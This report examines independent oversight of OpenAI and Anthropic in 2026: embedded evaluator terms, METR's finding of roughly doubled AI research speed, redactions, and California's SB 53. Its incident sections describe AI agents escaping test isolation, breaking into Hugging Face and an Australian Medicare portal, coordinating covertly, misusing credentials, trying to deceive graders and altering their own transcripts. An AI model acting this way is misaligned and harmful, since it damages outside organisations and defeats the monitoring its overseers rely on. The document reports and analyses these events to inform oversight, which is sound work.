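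Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans to publish two reports and to list the questions it could not assess.

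METR has more freedom within its task. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the checkpoints, read records of the model's actions and design its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

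Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations to see what they leave out. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator using this kind of white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

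The table compares the arrangements that give each company's evaluators the most clearly described rights.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
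| Payment | None, but METR receives access and tokens | Not reported |
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None reported over Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo faces limits on using what staff say |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |
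| Duration | Not reported | Four months |

### What employees can tell an evaluator

The two arrangements differ most in how evaluators can use conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can publish what it learned only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI attests to it.

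Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitoring programs was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If Apollo has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that this happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

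The rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a published attestation commits the company to a statement that others may later disprove. But the rule also gives OpenAI the first chance to respond to an awkward fact, and an engineer may keep quiet if she expects her employer to work out who spoke. METR's proposal for private interviews would reduce that worry.

During its earlier work at Anthropic, METR learned of the error in the company's survey of 16 employees only because Anthropic told it. An evaluator who could talk freely to the staff might have found the error by asking them.

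Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, reports her complaint that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem really able to talk to employees. None of them can read employees' conversations on the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

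OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

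OpenAI's answer reasonably defends starting small, and the evaluators can read the reasoning and rewards from unreleased training runs, which is far more than outsiders could do before. But they still do not have the access of an employee, who can usually ask a colleague a question without getting approval first and can follow up something suspicious outside her assignment. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

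### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

On 5 November, METR published the results of an unusually deep investigation at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and had started well before them, so it did not come out of the October agreement. It shows that evaluators can learn a lot from a company's internal data but may be able to share little of what they find.

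METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If models help build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before safety measures do. Outsiders can see how capable a developer's released models are, but they do not know which models the developer is already using internally.

The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data and employee surveys. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and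 was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

Three of those models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees gained access to each. A timeline based only on public launches would miss the months in which a new model was already helping Anthropic's researchers.

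METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
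| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| The index under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The index also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. This affects how many points a model gains by solving harder tasks, and therefore how steeply the recent scores rise. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not tell from the data alone whether the speed-up was closer to 1.1 or 2.9.

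METR's overall figure of about two also draws on interviews and other internal evidence. Most, but not all, of the team accepted it. The baseline is uncertain because Anthropic may have improved its models unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to specify and grade. A model could get much better at these without getting equally better at deciding which research is worth pursuing, for example.

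Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its earlier pace. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, which no outsider with only black-box access could have found out.

### Finding the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached a pace of about 1.2 without it.

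One researcher told METR in an interview that with AI, people now try many more experiments, whereas they used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR judged that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

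In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave little weight to this figure, the most dramatic it collected. The employees answered quickly, by clicking on emoji, and a person who works faster does not necessarily make the whole company faster. An experiment that takes an hour to program instead of two days may still have to wait for computing power, and its result may be useless.

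METR also looked for obstacles that could stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no convincing evidence of any. It said it had low confidence in this finding. Its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Comparing the findings with Anthropic's account

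Anthropic had reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervised the work it counted. Researchers interviewed by METR similarly said that progress came mainly from people working with AI's help, with early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The 26% figure cannot be used to check METR's estimate of the pace. The company may gain little speed if the quarter of the work that Claude leads is routine. Claude could also speed up research a great deal while people lead nearly all of it.

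Another of Anthropic's public claims was easier to compare with METR's evidence. In its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly but had less than doubled its speed. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added, in a statement missing from the public version, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

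METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The published wording agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it presented an uncertain estimate as if it were clearly below two.

METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the main assessment, saying that Anthropic appeared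 to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

This correction is more serious than METR's earlier corrections of small errors, because it concerns whether a safety policy should already have come into effect. A member of the public could not have made it, because someone reading the definite statement in the August report had no way of knowing that a less definite one existed.

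### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes their agreement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

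The redactions affect some findings more than others. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9, the interval around it and the results of other methods, so they can judge how fragile the estimate is. They have much less evidence for checking METR's conclusion that computing power was not the cause, because only Anthropic and METR have the full figures. The finding about obstacles may be the hardest to assess. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and METR was unsure of the answer.

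Researchers at METR and Anthropic had the full evidence, but METR wrote that both groups were very uncertain about the redacted material, much of which had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates. Other specialists might have weighed the evidence differently, but they couldn't see the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

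Anthropic told METR that it was redacting confidential details that might help competitors move faster. McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

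The safety argument is plausible for redacting a technique that another company could copy, but weaker for redacting evidence that only shows how large the acceleration is. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material is of each kind, and Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the same redactions. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, according to Brinsa.

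Anthropic might have had to publish more under the terms it announced in October. Those terms allow only narrowly defined redactions. The categories reported so far, such as customer data and model architecture, would not obviously cover evidence about the pace of research. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should clarify how narrow the categories are in practice.

A second evaluator could also study the same confidential evidence and publish its own estimate. If that estimate were close to METR's, readers would have more reason to trust both, and Anthropic would not have to disclose anything more. McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy. That analysis could make more of the evidence public, but Anthropic would again choose what to include.

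### How much six people can examine

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's six-person team at Anthropic is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expected the METR team, even with an employee's access, to spend most of its time keeping up with incident reports, test results and training records, and to leave some things unreviewed.

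METR's investigation of research speed supports his point about capacity. A small team spent 11 weeks on a few closely related questions and still could not answer some of them with confidence. Six embedded evaluators working at that depth could probably cover only a handful of subjects in a year. They would have to choose, for example, between checking a system card before a release and investigating a recent incident.

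Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand, who owns another security company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. A small team can be useful without reading everything. If it picks claims to check without telling the company in advance, staff have a reason to be careful with every claim, because they know any of them might be picked. This works only if the evaluators choose what to check. METR can do so to some extent at both companies, while Apollo agreed on its four claims with OpenAI beforehand.

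Experts quoted by CNA were also concerned about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers. The same few organisations are in demand at both companies. METR is now working at both, and a developer that wanted to replace it would have few groups with comparable experience to choose from. This gives METR some bargaining power over access and redactions, but a mistake in its methods could also affect what the public believes about both companies.

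## What incidents and employees have revealed

Embedded evaluators see only part of what a company does. Some facts about testing have instead come out because a model broke into someone else's systems or an employee spoke up.

Incidents can show whether a developer's earlier statements hold in conditions it did not choose. If a company writes that it tests its models in isolation, and one of them breaks into another organisation's systems during a test, the statement was at best too broad.

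### Four incidents and their delays

In 2026 three developers' models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | 5 days, or 10 until the public knew whose agents they were |
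| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Canberra time | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 83 days to the government, about 14 weeks to the public |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Not reported | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Not reported | Not reported; public by late September | Less than 5 months |

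Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents, but the company did not know which model was behind it. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used a model with public weights.

The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its systems led OpenAI to investigate, and it found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies' records matched, which is much stronger evidence than either company's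 account alone. OpenAI announced its involvement one day after making the connection, so most of the delay came from its failure to notice the attack.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was also slow to report what it had found. It had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. It therefore took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. (Counting from 18 June, the date in the United States, gives a total of 84 days instead of 83.)

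According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said the second delay occurred because it was validating and investigating the facts. It emailed its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The government was responsible for some of the public's wait, since it did not inform the prime minister's office until nine days after the email. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 23 September.

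OpenAI and Albanese both said there was no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. But the agent had read non-public files and, according to OpenAI's email, had also created a small test file on the server.

Less information is available about the other two cases. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic blamed the breaches, which involved models including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, on misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language news report on the Medicare breach, mentions that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, but the Claude breaches began earlier.

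### Why the known incidents are a poor sample

Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI found that breach by searching the records of billions of test and training runs, and without that search it might never have been discovered. Because developers that search thoroughly will find more incidents than those that hardly look, the table cannot show which developer's models are most likely to break into other systems, and a developer missing from it may not have searched.

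In a 28 July update to its first statement on the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had since found more cases in which its models used exposed credentials, involving four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident and a few accounts in other evaluations. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

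Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they occur in ordinary use, because developers often switch off some safeguards for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reports that, in its own preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack outside systems during such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Still, one incident is enough to disprove an absolute claim, such as that a model under test cannot reach the internet.

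### Two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint one. The joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood posted a short summary on 27 August.

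| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and training records, with help from outside security advisers | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Subject | The intrusion, its causes in training, OpenAI's response and planned repairs | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
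| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work |

The two reports agree on the main events. The agents were supposed to work separately on hacking exercises, but they found a way to leave one another messages and began to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model that was never intended for release, and the other 5% were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

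Both reports also put some of the blame on exercises that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises in ExploitGym had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the collection but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

The outsiders added that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. OpenAI had explained the attack in July, and again in its technical report, as an attempt to obtain the solutions to the exercises, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their answers would be graded.

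Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that a grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to make their cheating seem legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the technical report, acknowledged that continuing the attack had not improved the agents' scores.

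Blocking access to the solutions might have been enough if the agents were only trying to obtain them. If they were trying to deceive the grader, a developer also has to consider other ways they might do so, including by altering the records of their own work.

The reports appear to conflict on whether the agents succeeded in altering those records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which part of the record did not match what the agent had done. OpenAI may keep separate logs for its monitors, but Wijk and colleagues thought that a grader would probably have used transcripts like the ones they examined. The changes they found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler changes and found none, but could not rule them out.

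### What the outsiders could not establish

Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The team did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the summary posted by Redwood, repeats this point. The joint report is therefore not confirmation of OpenAI's report.

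The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use after the incident. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The team revised their report significantly after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the revisions also show how much a reviewer's findings can depend on which records the developer chooses.

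Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. Sol made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Sol had taken part in the attack. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

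OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. It also removed some information about how the main model was trained. The team said OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team also acknowledged, as METR had in its Frontier Risk Report, that wanting to keep good relations with developers had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

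One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. The joint report falls well short of that standard. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents had done on its own systems, and without the joint report, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents wrote to one another.

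### Comparing the findings with OpenAI's earlier statements

OpenAI's 20 July post about the unreleased model that had left its sandbox described a new monitor that could stop a long task partway through. The intrusion had already happened by then, but the public did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately left those safeguards off during the Hugging Face evaluation. Someone who had read only the first post could easily have assumed that the monitor also covered OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities.

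In August OpenAI said that it had historically focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on programming by its own staff, and less on research workloads such as training and tests. The description in the July post may have been accurate for the use it covered, but the agents did the most damage in a different setting.

OpenAI's first statement on the intrusion, published on 21 July, also described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". This can only have referred to the intended design, because OpenAI explained in the same statement that the models had reached the internet. In the August report it disclosed that the isolation had been failing for weeks:

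- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
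- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed the warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. It also wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

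In the July statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This was true of the activity inside OpenAI, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has reported testing this claim.

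The evidence for the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because most of them fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, so this part of its account is probably reliable, though it may be incomplete. Current or former employees may be the only people who could say whom the internal team told in May and what happened next.

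### Employees as a source before 2026

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Until it did so, the lack of public criticism from former staff was poor evidence that they had no criticisms.

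A month before the Vox report, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relays a report in The Information, says it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Employees can also reveal how a company carries out its published policies. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months previously. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with that report, but one example doesn't show how common such short periods are.

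Also in spring 2025, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced on LinkedIn that he had moved to another job in the company three weeks earlier. OpenAI had set up the team to track catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI had announced neither the change nor the removal of his predecessor. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had recently reorganised its safety work, placing governance under its Safety Advisory Group and spreading the Preparedness work over several teams. An outsider who had read only the company's safety framework would not have known that the people responsible for it had changed.

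### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story republished by KJZZ. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

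OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond this.

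The researchers gave their account on 8 October in posts on X and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

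Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. This shows that he shared something, but not whether OpenAI's policies allowed it.

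OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

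Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three and cited their handling of information as the reason. Korbak, Balesni and the Journal's sources also agree that contact with outside safety organisations was part of the case. The two sides dispute whether the three broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

All three researchers had recently expressed alarm about AI on social media, which could have given OpenAI a motive. But Korbak had written that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, so the company had tolerated at least some open criticism. Thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people had not seen the evidence. To settle the question, an outsider would need to see the policy, the material the three had shared and any permission they had been given.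 METR presumably knows what it received, but may not know what OpenAI had authorised.

The researchers Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI instead announced METR as one of its embedded evaluators.

The letter's warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak is much harder to check. Thezvi notes that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company, or not wanted to discuss colleagues in public. As with incidents, the employees who speak up are not a representative sample. People with a grievance have more reason to talk than satisfied ones, and some with the most serious concerns may have the most to lose by talking.

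## What laws require developers to publish and let authorities check

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI decided what to publish, which outsiders to give access, and which questions they could investigate. Governments have begun to take some of these decisions away from developers. California requires large developers to publish safety documents and bans misleading statements about the most serious risks. The European Union also lets officials demand documents and test models themselves.

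### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers any developer that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

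A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks from models used only inside the company. The developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Stelling and colleagues had found companies weakening their frameworks without clearly explaining why, and this rule should make that harder.

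Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough. If Google released a model above the computing threshold today and published its card weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would probably break the law. But SB 53 does not specify which tests to run or how many trials to report, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can just state that it used none.

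Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain any of these reports under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

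SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, certain unsupervised crimes by a model, or a model escaping control. The ban could therefore cover a false claim about safeguards against biological weapons, but would not cover one about how much a chatbot flatters its users. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect a developer that honestly miscounted its test results.

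Only the attorney general can sue for violations, which carry a maximum penalty of $1 million each. Legislators had reduced this from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on misleading statements but face no fine for breaking it.

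Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator with a reason to ask for both versions could later compare them.

### Protection for employees who report problems

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

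The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that someone had switched off a monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

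This part of SB 53 also protects employees only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 concerns their contact with outside safety organisations. Even if everything they told METR was true and important, this part of the law would not have protected them for telling METR. They would have had much stronger protection if they had taken the same concerns to the attorney general.

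### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. Legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about those precautions, and relies on government to verify their claims. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

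The Hugging Face intrusion was the first big test of the incident rules, and OpenAI apparently did not have to report it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena describe the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, that this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. They thought the intrusion might meet the first two conditions, but that the third would be the hardest to meet.

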